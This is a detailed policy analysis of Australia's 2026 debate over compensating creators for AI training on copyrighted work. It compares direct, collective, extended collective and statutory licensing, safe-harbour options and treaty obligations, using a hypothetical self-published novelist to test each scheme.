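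Creative organisations believed the government had committed to the kind of licensing they already wanted. Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors said AI companies must seek permission and offer payment. Annabelle Herd, head of the Australian Recording Industry Association, told AdNews that artists would decide what their work was worth, "not the Government and not a technology company".

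Albanese had spoken more loosely, of control rather than consent, and a government could argue that an artist who can opt out still has a form of control. His promise about price is harder to reconcile with a fee that a tribunal sets, or that an organisation negotiates for artists who never joined it.

Albanese also used the speech to argue for legislating, saying that no country had yet got the issue right and that Australia should help to build a solution. He said he was serious about attracting investment in advanced AI, and set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the work. According to Hamilton Locke, the office's stated aims included unlocking AI training in Australia. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, said creators and AI companies were in a stalemate that needed leadership from government. Ministers were therefore planning some kind of change, even though Rowland's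 decision on the exception still stood.

### The September leak

The government's proposals became public on Tuesday 15 September, when Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential consultation document, "AI on Australian Terms", in the Senate. The ABC reported on them the next day. Information Age described two options. Under the first, a company that had made deals with enough rights holders could train on any Australian material whose owner had not protected it. Under the second, organisations representing an industry would license its work, including work by non-members. Under both options, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work.

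The document's key principles included compensation and control, as well as certainty for everyone involved, including AI companies. Pocock told the Senate that the government was promising one thing in public and proposing another in consultation. Labor replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

Michaelia Cash, the Coalition's shadow attorney-general, called the proposals "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". She was right that both options left it to owners to act, but unlike the exception Rowland had rejected, they would require companies to pay. That difference could matter a great deal to an author who mainly wants to be paid, though perhaps not much to one who wants to be asked for permission. Cash preferred to enforce the existing law and make companies negotiate with all rights holders. Sarah Hanson-Young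 of the Greens accused the government of secretly trying to appease technology companies.

OpenAI had been in talks with officials that week. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, reportedly told The Australian that the company was not ready to discuss training its models locally until it got past the "gating problem" of copyright. Dean Ormston, chief executive of APRA AMCOS, responded that investment conditional on a country rewriting its intellectual property law "is not investment". He said his organisation wanted AI training to happen in Australia and would negotiate a price if the companies explained what they needed.

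This exchange shows why Ayres spoke of a stalemate. Ormston's offer could cover the songs that APRA AMCOS represents, but a company training a general-purpose model also wants novels, news, photographs and millions of web pages by people who don't belong to a collecting society. O'Leary complained about "copyright barriers" without explaining why OpenAI could not start with the organisations that were ready to sell licences.

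Beeban Kidron and Ed Newton-Rex, who had helped stop the British government's opt-out proposal, warned Australia against a similar one (Stan, 2026, *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia*). Their experience is relevant to the politics, because British ministers also began by presenting an opt-out as a compromise. It is less relevant to payment, because the British plan did not require developers to pay for work whose owners had not opted out.

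The international groups that wrote to Albanese on 19 October were more worried about the effect on existing deals. The News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories described one proposal as a safe harbour, which would protect a company from copyright claims if it paid into a common fund or reached a set number of deals. They predicted that such a rule would destroy the growing market for voluntary licences. A developer that had met its quota would have less reason to negotiate with another publisher, although it might still pay for material that is not freely available online.

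By 2 November the government had still released no legislative text. That day the Digital Creators Coalition wrote to the prime minister about the options it understood the government was considering: statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas. It accused the government of reversing its position with no material change in the facts. The investment on offer had grown considerably since Rowland's announcement, though little had changed about copyright itself.

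### Where things stood in December 2026

The committee reported on 24 November without choosing between the models, so ministers could still adopt any of them. On 7 December Bansal wrote that the government was still consulting and that draft legislation was expected in early 2027. By then the government had given no sign of a formal response to the committee.

In July Albanese said he aimed to bring legislation on national AI standards to Parliament early in 2027. These standards chiefly concern where companies build data centres and how much power and water they use. He promised in the same speech that the law would protect artists' control, but gave no separate date for this. Hamilton Locke, writing about the copyright consultation, also expected draft legislation in early 2027.

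Ministers could put copyright in the same bill as the data-centre standards or deal with it separately. A single bill would make it harder for senators to support the standards while rejecting the copyright changes. If the government first publishes a draft for comment, as it often does with complicated laws, Parliament might not vote on paying creators until well after early 2027.

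## Payment by agreement

Ministers could carry out Recommendation 31 without setting a price themselves. An AI company can already buy a direct licence from a single rights holder, or a voluntary collective licence from a collecting society acting for members who have agreed to take part. New legislation could also allow extended collective licences, in which a company and a society agree a contract and the law extends it to similar works by people who never joined the society, unless they opt out.

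How well each scheme works depends a good deal on how big the copyright owner is. A small owner might be an Australian novelist who publishes her own crime fiction through online bookstores. She has never assigned her copyright to a publisher, has no agent, and belongs to no collecting society.

### Direct licences

Either side can open or end talks on a direct licence. The contract lists the works, the length of the licence and the permitted uses, such as training a model or summarising articles for a chatbot's users. The owner usually supplies clean files, sometimes of paywalled material. The company pays a fixed sum, instalments or a share of revenue. If the owner is a publisher, its writers receive whatever their own contracts provide.

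Technology companies cite these deals as proof that the market works. AIIA's *Submission on the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) listed OpenAI's agreements with the German publisher Axel Springer in December 2023 and with the Financial Times, News Corp and TIME in 2024. The News Corp agreement covered several Australian newspapers, although the parties negotiated it overseas. In May 2025 Amazon signed a deal with The New York Times to use its content in the Alexa assistant and for training. Microsoft was testing revenue sharing with two American publishers.

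Every seller on that list is a news or magazine publisher, and some of the contracts at least partly cover showing users current articles with attribution. The contracts are good evidence that developers will pay large publishers for fresh, well-organised material, but they provide little evidence about the market for novels or photographs. Lawsuits also encourage deals. Universal Music signed a licence with the music generator Udio in October 2025 as part of a copyright settlement.

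Book publishers often have to ask their authors before they can sell training rights. When HarperCollins agreed in 2024 to license some of its nonfiction, it invited each author to opt in. In early 2025 the Melbourne publisher Black Inc. asked its authors to let it license their books to AI companies and gave them a few days to decide.

The self-published novelist doesn't get a letter like that. She could offer her books to a developer herself, but drawing up the contract would probably cost more than the books are worth to the developer. An online marketplace with standard terms might eventually help her. Until then, she will earn nothing from a developer that obeys Australian law and relies on direct licences, because it will leave her books out. A developer that ignores the law may copy them from a pirate site, in which case she will be paid only if she finds out and sues.

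Screenrights, the collecting society for film and television, warned in its *Submission responding to the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) that work taken from small owners also lowers the price large owners can charge, because it acts as a free substitute.

### Voluntary collective licences

A collecting society can replace thousands of negotiations with one, if its members have authorised it to license that particular use of their work. A member can refuse to take part.

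The society has to keep track of which members are in, which have withdrawn and which works each licence covers. Copyright Agency's *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) acknowledged that a licence can become unviable if too many members withdraw, which hurts the remaining members as well as the buyer. In film, a single production may have several owners, and many never reply. Screenrights found that inaction stops voluntary licences in its sector more than resistance does, and that chasing every owner eventually costs too much.

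Australian collecting societies were selling some AI licences by 2026, though not yet for training on books. In May 2025 Copyright Agency extended its annual business licence to let employees paste news articles into workplace AI tools. Under the licence, the tool's provider may not keep the material for its own development, and the business may not use it to replace a subscription or make products for sale. According to Copyright Agency's *Collective licensing for AI* (2026), journal articles and other content were to follow in mid-2026.

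On 30 March the Copyright Agency began asking its members about licences for training language models, and it was still consulting them in May (Copyright Agency, 2026). It had described AI licensing as a rapidly growing market in *Copyright protections for Australian creators* (2025), which was true of licences for workplace tools but premature for training licences.

Societies abroad had moved faster. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency was developing a licence for generative AI, and the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States had one licence for training AI systems and another for workplace use. In Sweden, the songwriters' society STIM launched a licence in September 2025 that lets AI companies train on its members' music in return for royalties.

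To benefit from schemes like these, the novelist would have to join Copyright Agency. It could then ask for her consent to training, and would pay her after it had sold a licence and worked out her share. If she didn't join, the licence would not cover her books and she would receive nothing. The same could happen if she joined but missed the email asking for her consent, because an opt-in system treats silence as refusal, even though she might have been happy with the terms.

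### Four years without a request

Many creative organisations want the government to stop there and make companies use the licences that existing law allows. They can cite APRA AMCOS's evidence that it had gone four years without a request from a major AI platform. In September, the society said there had been "not one phone call" from OpenAI and that the company had no intention of paying.

C21Media's *SPA calls for ‘consent, compensation, transparency’ in Australia’s approach to AI* reported Screen Producers Australia's three demands. The group listed consent first, and producers who want companies to ask before copying can already get that through a voluntary licence. Screenrights, from the same industry, reached a different conclusion. Producers with valuable catalogues can negotiate for themselves more easily than many of the smaller owners Screenrights surveyed.

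The campaign for voluntary licensing began well before the committee existed. Williams (2026), in *Australia backs AI licensing under copyright rules*, described how music, publishing, screen and news organisations gathered at Parliament House in March and argued that existing copyright rules should govern AI training. In November a former chair of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator, called for licensing negotiations or court intervention instead of the proposed reforms, and warned of a constitutional challenge (Australasian Lawyer, *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms*, 2026).

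AI companies and their supporters reply that developers cannot license millions of works one at a time. The chief executive of Good Ancestors, who wants a training permit instead, made this case most fully in The Strategist. The article argues that training uses material from around the world, more than Australian collecting societies and their foreign partners can license. A company could therefore sign every licence on offer and still face lawsuits from owners it could not identify or reach. The article also argues that a model trained only on easily licensed material would fall behind the leading ones. In September OpenAI and Anthropic asked for conditional approval to train on Australian creative work, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic push Australia for ‘conditional’ AI training approval* (2026).

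Economists call the expense of finding an owner, agreeing terms and checking compliance a transaction cost. A licence makes sense only if the work is worth more to the developer than the owner's price plus these costs. If they came to $50 per owner, dealing with a million owners would cost $50 million, which a company planning to invest $21.6 billion could afford. Dealing with 100 million would cost $5 billion before any fees. The company also might not be able to find them all, because many people post under a screen name and leave no address.

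The argument about transaction costs is therefore strong for the open web but weak for music. APRA AMCOS represents so many songwriters that a developer does not need to contact them one by one, so these costs do not explain why no developer had contacted it. A likelier reason is that developers train their models overseas, but that does not settle whether a company that did ask could get everything it needed.

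The silence also makes it hard to judge the supply of licences. Copyright Agency saw no market failure in December 2025 and had approached developers itself. But five months later, it had no ready-made licence to sell to a company that wanted to train on Australian books. It also conceded that developers may have little incentive to sign when nobody can see what they have copied and they think the legal risk is small.

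The best argument for changing the law is the risk of a lawsuit from a copyright owner who hasn't licensed their work. A developer with permission for 95% of its collection still infringes copyright in the rest. It could leave out the unlicensed works, but nobody has shown publicly how much worse the resulting model would be.

### How an extended collective licence works

Extended collective licensing comes from the Nordic countries, which adopted it in the early 1960s for broadcasting. A radio station could sign a contract with the society that represented most local composers, but it also played music by people the society did not represent, and could not find them all before each programme. The law extended the society's contract to those people and required the society to pay them. Nordic countries later used the same method for photocopying in schools and for putting library collections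 online.

Screenrights proposed a general law for Australia under which societies could apply to license new uses as they arose. A developer or society would first define the use, such as training a language model on Australian novels. A society representing many owners of such works would seek its members' consent and then apply to a public authority, probably the ACCC, which already authorises some of the societies' arrangements with their members. If the authority approved, the society would advertise the scheme, and owners could exclude any or all of their works.

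The society would then negotiate with the developer over price and conditions, which might include limits on what the finished model could produce. The developer could not start copying under the licence until the two had agreed. This would give the society more bargaining power than a statutory licence, because some statutory licences let a user start using a work after promising to pay a fee that a tribunal sets later. The society would have to treat members and non-members equally when it shared out the money. Anyone who had not opted out would lose the right to sue over uses the licence covered.

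The self-published novelist could enter such a scheme without knowing it. If the society advertises in the trade press and on its website in March and she misses the notice, the developer can lawfully copy her books in September. The society then owes her what it would owe a member in her position, but she receives the money only if the society finds her or she comes forward. If she sees the notice and is willing to take part, she can do nothing and still be better off than under a voluntary licence, which would leave her out.

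If she discovers the licence later and objects, the developer can delete her books from its dataset, but removing their influence from a finished model is much harder. The Attorney-General's Department asked in its consultation paper what would happen if an owner opted out partway through training or after a product went on sale. Screenrights answered that regulations and individual contracts could settle this. Thomson Reuters' *On a collision course* also identified withdrawal of consent as a difficulty with extended licences. A contract might give the developer certainty by letting it keep models already trained on her books, while barring it from using her books in the next one.

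### When a society is representative enough

The law lets a society license non-members' work only if the society has a strong connection with the owners in that field. According to Screenrights, Sweden requires "substantial representation", a test of how many of the relevant owners the society already represents. Britain also requires the informed consent of a substantial proportion of the society's members, so a large membership is not enough if too few members support the licence. Neither country's test sets a fixed percentage, and Screenrights expected the assessment to vary with the works and the owners most affected.

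The result will depend heavily on how the authority defines the field. Copyright Agency might well qualify for novels from established publishers. Its case would be weaker for all fiction on sale in Australia, because many self-published authors have no connection with it. No society would come close to qualifying for all the text on the web. Extended licensing would therefore help least with web text, even though developers have the most trouble finding owners there and AI companies complain about this part of the problem most.

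Consent is also less certain than Screenrights suggested. Screenrights emailed about 2,300 Australian members in late 2025 and received 291 usable answers. Of the members who gave them, 99 were interested in licensing work to generative AI companies for fair pay, 104 were not, and 88 were unsure. Screenrights reported that 64.2% were either willing or not opposed, which includes everyone who was unsure.

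Screenrights then excluded the 104 people who had rejected licensing and the 33 who said they could license directly and didn't want a collective licence. It asked the others whether they would support changing the Copyright Act to make collective licensing easier. Of the 152 who answered, 102 said yes, about two-thirds of that group but only about a third of everyone who took part in the survey. The question did not mention covering non-members or requiring them to opt out. The survey gives better evidence that small owners need help, because only 33 of the 187 people who had not rejected licensing said they had the resources to license alone.

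Copyright Agency saw little use for extended licences in text and images. It told the government that, given its existing voluntary arrangements, running one would cost too much relative to the value of the extra works. The two societies may both be right about their own industries. But the government recognised in its consultation paper that an extended licensing law achieves nothing if no society uses it, so a new law would not help novelists if Copyright Agency never applied for authority.

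Britain's experience suggests that this could happen. Its rules on extended licensing, which Screenrights recommended as a model, date from 2014. The Copyright Licensing Agency applied to run a scheme under them and withdrew its application in 2018.

Spain tried to apply the idea to AI. In November 2024 its culture ministry published a draft decree that would have let collecting societies grant extended licences for training general-purpose models, with an opt-out for owners. Writers, illustrators and other creators objected strongly, and the ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025. Much of the opposition came from people the scheme would have paid, which suggests that payment alone may not win over creators in Australia.

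Supporters hope that one licence could serve both sides. Rita Matulionyte, who teaches law at Macquarie University in Sydney, described proposals in *AI, Copyright and Collective Licensing* (2026) that would arguably pay rights holders while giving developers a "one-stop shop". She drew on interviews with people in Australia's AI and creative industries, and raised the question of how local conditions affect which model suits a country.

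On 24 September Matulionyte published an analysis of Australia's planned legislation on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. The News/Media Alliance cited it when objecting to "a vague form of" extended licensing. The complaint was fair, because Information Age mentioned no test of representativeness in its account of the leaked proposal. Without such a test, a society with few members could sell rights to the work of many people.

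### Opting out and control

Supporters and opponents of extended licensing both say they want creators to keep control. In *Extended Collective Licensing*, Screenrights called the system voluntary because an owner can negotiate directly or withhold permission. The News/Media Alliance objected that it reverses copyright's usual rule that users must ask first. Britain's Creators' Rights Alliance reported in *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026) that all 23 of its members had signed a letter urging Australia not to adopt an opt-out for AI training.

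Much of this disagreement is about what control means. An opt-out can let owners stop a use of their work, as long as they hear about the scheme in time and developers respect their choice. But if control means that nobody may use a work until its owner has agreed, no opt-out can provide it, however well designed. The novelist who never saw the notice had only the right to opt out, and in practice she had no chance to use it.

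The European Union's highest court faced a similar problem in *Soulier and Doke* (2016). A French law let a society license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. The court accepted that silence could amount to consent, but only if each author had been told about the planned use and how to prevent it. The EU's 2019 copyright directive later allowed extended licences with only public notice, provided owners can opt out easily and at any time. Neither rule binds Australia. Writing to every author would protect them better than advertising, but it would bring back much of the expense that extended licensing is supposed to avoid.

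The Digital Creators Coalition argued that the government's proposals, including extended licensing, would breach several treaties and end the market for voluntary licences. The treaty argument is hard to apply to every extended licence, because Nordic countries have used them for about sixty years while belonging to the main copyright conventions. The effect on the market would depend on how easily owners could opt out. A large publisher that could leave the scheme easily could still refuse a poor offer and negotiate its own licence. AIIA also opposed extended licensing, saying it would force owners into licences regardless of their preference, but owners would have the right to opt out.

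Some technology companies point to the American government's preference for letting the market develop. AIIA noted that the US Copyright Office had declined in May 2025 to recommend compulsory licensing. The same report did not rule out extended collective licensing if the market failed for particular kinds of work.

The government's paper warned that if too many owners opted out of an extended licence, a society's costs of running it could exceed the benefits, especially if developers most wanted the work of the owners who left. Screenrights expected many major owners to leave and license directly, and said that if most owners refused, the market would be working correctly. That is a reasonable defence of choice, but it means developers cannot rely on an extended licence for the complete coverage they want.

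Owners would also need a practical way to opt out. AIIA praised tools such as robots.txt, a website file that lists the pages automated programs should avoid, and noted that OpenAI lets site owners use it to block its training crawler. The novelist could add this file to her own website, but not to an online bookstore or a pirate site that had posted her books. Screenrights supported extended licences but opposed making owners opt out digitally, because AI companies routinely collect material from news sites that have tried to block them.

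Some Nordic rules put less of the burden on owners. Screenrights noted that Sweden and Norway exclude works from certain extended licences when the collecting society has special reason to think the owner would object. That might cover a novelist who had publicly refused to license her work for AI, provided the society knew of her refusal. Norway's extended licence for making audiovisual works available also excludes works that the author has already licensed directly. An Australian law could go further by excluding whole categories of work, including recordings that carry Indigenous cultural knowledge, unless their owners opted in.

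The novelist would find a register kept by the collecting society much easier to use than the digital protection the leaked proposal expected of creators, because she would only have to list her name and titles once. Developers would then have to check every copy they collected against the register, including copies with missing or misspelt titles. Screenrights thought this was reasonable to expect of companies with their resources, and that they would have to do it under voluntary licences anyway.

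## Payment without individual permission

Parliament could let AI companies train on creative work without permission if they met certain conditions. A statutory licence would allow this for a fee, and copyright owners could not refuse. In 2026 the government also reportedly considered two safe harbours, which would protect a company from copyright claims once it had paid into a fund or signed enough deals. These schemes appeal to developers that want to copy almost everything. They would differ greatly in how they treat self-published novelists who belong to no collecting society.

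### How the education licence works

Australia's best-known statutory licence covers schools and universities. The government appointed Copyright Agency to run it for text and images, as the agency's *What is the Statutory Education Licence* explains.

Before a Brisbane high school can copy a chapter of the novelist's book for a class, the body that runs the school must have sent the collecting society a remuneration notice. Under section 113Q of the *Copyright Act 1968*, this is a written promise to pay "equitable remuneration", meaning a fair fee, and to help the society collect and distribute it. The notice stays in force until the school body revokes it, which takes at least three months. The school body can make this promise without knowing the price, and nobody contacts the novelist.

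A teacher can then copy all or part of the book under section 113P of the *Copyright Act 1968*. The copying must be solely for educational purposes, and the amount must not "unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests" of the copyright owner. The school must also follow any agreement with the society and any relevant ruling of the Copyright Tribunal. A school that meets these conditions does not infringe copyright. But if the school body later agrees to sell the copy for profit, the Act treats the licence as never having applied.

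In the last step, the society and the school body agree on a payment under section 113R of the *Copyright Act 1968*. If they cannot agree, either can ask the Tribunal to set the amount, and its decision can apply to copying that has already happened. The society then divides the money among copyright owners.

The teacher does not have to find the owner, read a website's terms or check whether a copy is pirated. Copyright Agency told the government that the licence also covers material behind digital locks, and that teachers use it to share song lyrics from infringing websites. These rules save schools a lot of work, but they would be much more contentious if they applied to a company building a commercial product.

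### A licence for AI training

The education licence would not cover commercial AI training, because the copying must be solely for education. Copyright Agency says the licence can cover a teacher who pastes an article into a chatbot for a lesson, if the chatbot's provider cannot keep the article. Parliament would have to create a separate licence for developers.

Australia already has statutory licences for some businesses, including for recording musical works, broadcasting sound recordings and retransmitting free-to-air television. Copyright Agency said commercial agreements now cover most of the activities these licences allow. Both sides negotiate knowing that the Tribunal can step in if they can't agree, so the statutory licence is mainly a fallback. An AI licence might also be mainly a fallback for music, where a developer can negotiate with an established society, but it would have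 a larger role for web text, where there is often nobody to negotiate with.

If Parliament followed the education model, a developer would send a notice to one or more societies, start copying and settle the fee later. The developer would gain permission to use works whose owners it could not find, which would remove the legal risk that remains after it has signed every available licence. The novelist could not refuse, but she would be owed a share of the fee. She would receive it only if the society found her and knew that the developer had used her books.

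A developer could keep its costs down by disputing how much of the material it copied deserved payment. Copyright Agency has already agreed with schools to leave certain classes of website material out of fee negotiations, although teachers may still copy it. That concession may be reasonable for a worksheet that its author put online for anyone to use. But if AI companies won the same concession for the open web, they could lawfully copy millions of blogs without paying the bloggers.

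Parliament would also have to decide where developers could get their copies. If it adopted the education rule unchanged, a company could download novels from a pirate library and pay the same fee as one that bought them. Limiting the licence to lawfully obtained copies would prevent this and protect publishers' income from subscriptions.

Screenrights (2025) opposed a statutory licence for AI, partly because nobody had demonstrated a widespread market failure and developers were signing some licences. Like Copyright Agency, it opposed a scheme it might have been paid to run. When Australia's law reform commission considered whether to repeal existing statutory licences, educational institutions and governments that relied on them criticised them in evidence (ALRC, 2019).

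### Paying into a fund

The fund version of the safe harbour would protect a developer from copyright claims in exchange for what the News/Media Alliance (2026) called "donations into a funding pool". The government has published no details. The most developed public version comes from Good Ancestors, the policy group that wants a training permit.

In The Strategist, the group's chief executive described a permit that any organisation could buy to train AI in Australia. The holder would have to meet the government's data-centre expectations and respect opt-outs by Australian copyright owners. In return, it would get legal certainty that copyright did not restrict its training, and help connecting new sites to power. The permit fee would go into general government revenue. Creators would be paid from a separate public fund modelled on the Public Lending Right, which compensates Australian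 authors and publishers for sales lost to library lending.

The company would benefit from a predictable bill that did not rise with each book it copied, and it would not have to work out who owned the rights to them. A creator without a deal would receive whatever the fund's rules provided, which might be unrelated to how developers had used the work.

The Public Lending Right pays according to how many copies of a book public libraries hold, and a book normally needs at least 50 copies to qualify. If a new fund copied this rule, a novelist who sells through online bookstores might get nothing. The fund could instead pay every registered author a flat amount. This would reach her easily but would be closer to an arts grant than a fee for the use of her books.

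Companies would do best to settle the amount early, before anyone knew how much the copying was worth, and then train as many models as possible for the same payment, whether or not the fund reached the $350 million a year alleged in June. If the fee depended on Australian sales, a company could train a model in Queensland for worldwide use and pay only on its Australian revenue, a small part of the total. A fee based on worldwide revenue, or on the computing power used in training, would be harder to minimise.

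Another weakness is that a future government could keep collecting permit fees while cutting payments to creators, because the permit is separate from the fund and no law would require the two amounts to match. Copyright Agency's chief executive had this risk in mind when she objected to leaving creators dependent on future governments. Good Ancestors sees the separation as an advantage because nobody would have to trace the contents of each dataset before paying creators.

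### Signing enough deals

The other safe harbour, from the consultation document that Pocock tabled in September, would open unprotected Australian material to any company that had made deals with enough rights holders. Information Age reported no figure for "enough" and no payment to owners outside the deals. The novelist would therefore receive nothing, even though the company's deals with other people would allow it to copy her books. An extended collective licence would at least require the society to pay her on the same terms as its members.

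A quota would also weaken the bargaining position of the publishers that did negotiate. Suppose the law required 20 deals and 100 publishers could supply them. Each publisher would know that the company needed only 20 of them, and that any publisher left out would lose the right to charge for its unprotected work. Some would accept a low offer to avoid getting nothing. If the company signed 20 small publishers for $100,000 each, it would get access to all other unprotected work for $2 million.

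Parliament could make this harder by requiring deals that covered a large share of each creative industry, measured by revenue, and by excluding companies connected to the developer. It would probably also need to set a minimum price. But a public body would then have to decide what a fair price was, which the quota was supposed to leave to the market.

The government's News Bargaining Incentive applies a similar idea to news. Digital platforms that do not make commercial deals with publishers must pay a charge, which goes to the news sector. According to the Australian Government's *NBI legislation finalised*, ministers raised the extra weighting for regional journalists, small and medium publishers and media serving underrepresented communities from 10% to 20%. They also added grants for publishers and start-ups with annual revenue below $150,000.

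This plan does more for small publishers than the leaked quota, because a newspaper with no deal can still receive money. It also leaves copyright unchanged, so a platform that pays the charge gains no right to copy the newspaper's articles. The government could put a similar charge on AI companies and keep the copyright owner's right to refuse, but the charge would not give developers the permission they want.

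In November the government was reportedly considering exempting music from any changes, according to The Point's *‘A tax haven for cultural content’* (2026). The music industry rejected the idea, and Pocock called it a "divide and conquer strategy". Treating music differently has a sensible economic basis, because its collecting societies can license many songs at once. The exemption would also have removed the scheme's best-organised opponents, leaving novelists and illustrators with fewer allies.

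### Copyright Plus and India's mandatory licence

On 28 October, the University of New South Wales published another proposal. *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) described a framework meant to give Australian creators a fairer deal "without turning back the clock on AI". The name suggests that copyright would stay in place with something added, perhaps a new right to payment, and the quoted phrase suggests that AI training would continue. Neither establishes whether a creator could refuse. UNSW's summary of its aim is compatible with a statutory licence, a safe harbour or better voluntary licensing, so it would be premature to class Copyright Plus as any of these.

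India has a much more definite plan. In December 2025 its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper proposing a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any copyright work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not opt out. Developers would pay royalties as a share of revenue once they commercialised their systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a single national body would collect the money and distribute it through collecting societies and similar organisations.

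Like Australia's education licence, the Indian plan would replace the owner's right to refuse with a right to payment. But in Australia the school body and the society try to agree on a fee before the Tribunal becomes involved, while in India the government's committee would set the rate from the start. Charging a share of revenue would mean a start-up didn't have to pay before it had sold anything, but authors would earn nothing from a model that a company used only for research or never sold.

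India has not adopted the plan. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) told Albanese on 2 November that the Indian government had not moved forward with it after overwhelming opposition from the US government, the creative community and the technology sector. The Coalition opposes mandatory licences, but its claim about the plan's status is specific and would be easy for the Australian government to check.

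The Coalition quoted Nasscom, India's technology industry association, to show that technology companies also preferred voluntary deals. Nasscom had warned in February 2026 that legislating without first studying the market could displace commercial arrangements that were already working. The warning is a fair argument for studying the market first, but it is weaker evidence that the industry wanted to pay for licences, because Nasscom had earlier asked for a text and data mining exception under which its members would not have had to pay.

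### The three-step test

The main legal objection to these schemes is that they would breach Australia's treaty obligations. IMPF and its co-signatories told the prime minister in their July letter that the permit and fund would fail the "three-step test" in the Berne Convention and several trade agreements. The News/Media Alliance raised the test again in October, but neither letter includes a step-by-step analysis.

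Under the test, a country may let people copy works without permission only in certain special cases, and only if the copying does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author or other copyright owner. The test first appeared in the Berne Convention in 1967. Countries later wrote versions of it into the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), the WIPO Copyright Treaty and Australia's free trade agreement with the United States.

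The most useful ruling on what the words mean came from a World Trade Organization panel in 2000. The European Union had complained about an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel decided that a special case had to be clearly defined and narrow, and that an exemption covering most American bars and restaurants was too broad. It said that copying or playing a work conflicts with its normal exploitation if it competes with the ways owners usually earn money from the work, or with ways that are likely to become important. It also said that prejudice becomes unreasonable if it causes or could cause an unreasonable loss of income.

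A licence for AI training would have trouble meeting the requirement for a special case. Parliament could define training clearly enough, but a licence that let any company copy nearly all published work would not be narrow. A licence would have a better chance if it covered only works that developers could not reasonably license, such as web posts whose authors could not be identified.

Whether compulsory access conflicts with normal exploitation depends on the kind of work. Developers have paid HarperCollins and News Corp for training material, so compulsory access could undercut an existing market for licensing books and news. A conflict is harder to show for a forum post that nobody would have bought. Since the panel also counted likely future markets, each new licensing deal strengthens the industry's objection.

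Payment matters most in deciding whether any prejudice is unreasonable. The best reply to the treaty objection comes from the 1967 Stockholm conference that adopted the test. As an example, the delegates wrote in their report that making a rather large number of photocopies for use in industry might not unreasonably prejudice authors if national law required fair payment. So the delegates did not believe that businesses always had to ask before copying.

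The same report limits this reply, because the delegates thought that making a very large number of copies would conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and they did not suggest that payment would solve this. An AI developer makes only a few copies of each work but copies an enormous number of works, a situation the photocopying example does not cover. Australia's education licence has a condition similar to the treaty's wording on prejudice, and no government has taken Australia to the World Trade Organization over the licence. But copying a chapter for a class is a far narrower use than training a commercial model.

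A statutory licence with a fair fee, limited to works that are hard to license, can therefore reasonably be defended. There is very little defence for the quota, because it would allow commercial copying of the novelist's work without paying her.

The permit and fund also have a problem with national treatment, the rule that a country must protect foreign authors as it protects its own. IMPF and its co-signatories said that paying only Australians would breach every copyright treaty and free trade agreement Australia had joined. Good Ancestors could reply that the fund is cultural spending, like the Public Lending Right, which can be reserved for Australians because it is not a copyright royalty. But then American and British authors would receive no compensation for the use of their books, and the permit would be much harder to defend as reasonable. They would be entitled to a share if the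 fund were payment for copying. The proposed opt-out would also be limited to Australian owners, which would be difficult to call cultural spending.

Breaching a treaty would not automatically stop the scheme. The novelist could not sue in an Australian court for a breach of the Berne Convention, and only another government could bring a case at the World Trade Organization. The United States left its music exemption in place after losing a case there in 2000, and paid the Europeans about $3.3 million to cover three years. American opposition to the Indian plan suggests that the US government might object to an Australian one, although several of the companies that would benefit are American.

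### The industry letters and the case for small creators

About 60 organisations signed the letter of 19 October, including the Authors Guild, the Recording Industry Association of America and the newspaper association WAN-IFRA. Most are based outside Australia, but they have an interest because a company training AI in Queensland would copy their members' work too. The Digital Creators Coalition sent its letter two weeks later on behalf of groups from film, music, publishing, photography and other creative industries. Both letters urged the government to abandon all the options it was considering.

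Their strongest objection is that owners would lose control of their work. The News/Media Alliance said owners would effectively forfeit their rights unless they opted out or were among the "lucky few" that AI companies chose to negotiate with. The Coalition said that turning an exclusive right into a claim on a fund would stop owners from negotiating commercial terms. A statutory licence cannot fully answer this objection, because it works by removing the power to refuse. IMPF and its co-signatories had pointed out in July that some owners refuse for reasons other than price, such as damage to a brand or the misuse of culturally significant First Nations material.

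The education licence deals with part of this problem. Copyright Agency cited using Indigenous cultural material without following the proper protocols as an example of unreasonable prejudice, which puts that use outside the licence. An AI licence could exclude the same material and perhaps other sensitive categories, but it would still include a novel whose author simply did not want it used to train AI.

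The power to refuse also matters because creators can use it to get paid. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in 1710 the Statute of Anne gave British authors control over who reproduced their books, so they could earn a living by licensing that right to publishers. Licensing still works for a large publisher that an AI company wants to do business with, but it works poorly for the novelist, because no developer is likely to approach her about a few crime novels.

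Her position is the best argument for paying creators without asking them first, and some of the evidence for it comes from Copyright Agency, which sees no need for an AI licence. In the same submission, Copyright Agency said the education licence pays people who cannot make direct deals with schools because the cost and complexity are prohibitive. It also said a statutory licence costs less to run than a voluntary one and gives owners better returns. Cost and complexity are also the two main difficulties small creators have with AI companies. The comparison with education holds only if the collecting society can find out which works a developer used, or estimate it fairly.

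Sam Whiting, a media and communication academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, saw the dispute as an opportunity to rethink how artists are valued and paid, according to RMIT's *Why copyright changes could reimagine how artists are paid*. Whiting also thought protecting copyright remained important. The Strategist article promised creators more money, spread more widely, than direct licensing was likely to produce. It gave no figures, and whether creators received more would depend on how much the government put into the fund.

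Both industry groups predicted in their letters that creators would receive very little. The News/Media Alliance expected a pool too small for all its claimants, and the Coalition expected creators to receive a minuscule fraction of what their work was worth. They gave no figures either, and could hardly have done so before the government had proposed a rate. Their concern is most convincing for a fund with a fixed budget, whereas a tribunal that heard evidence about existing deals might set a higher fee.

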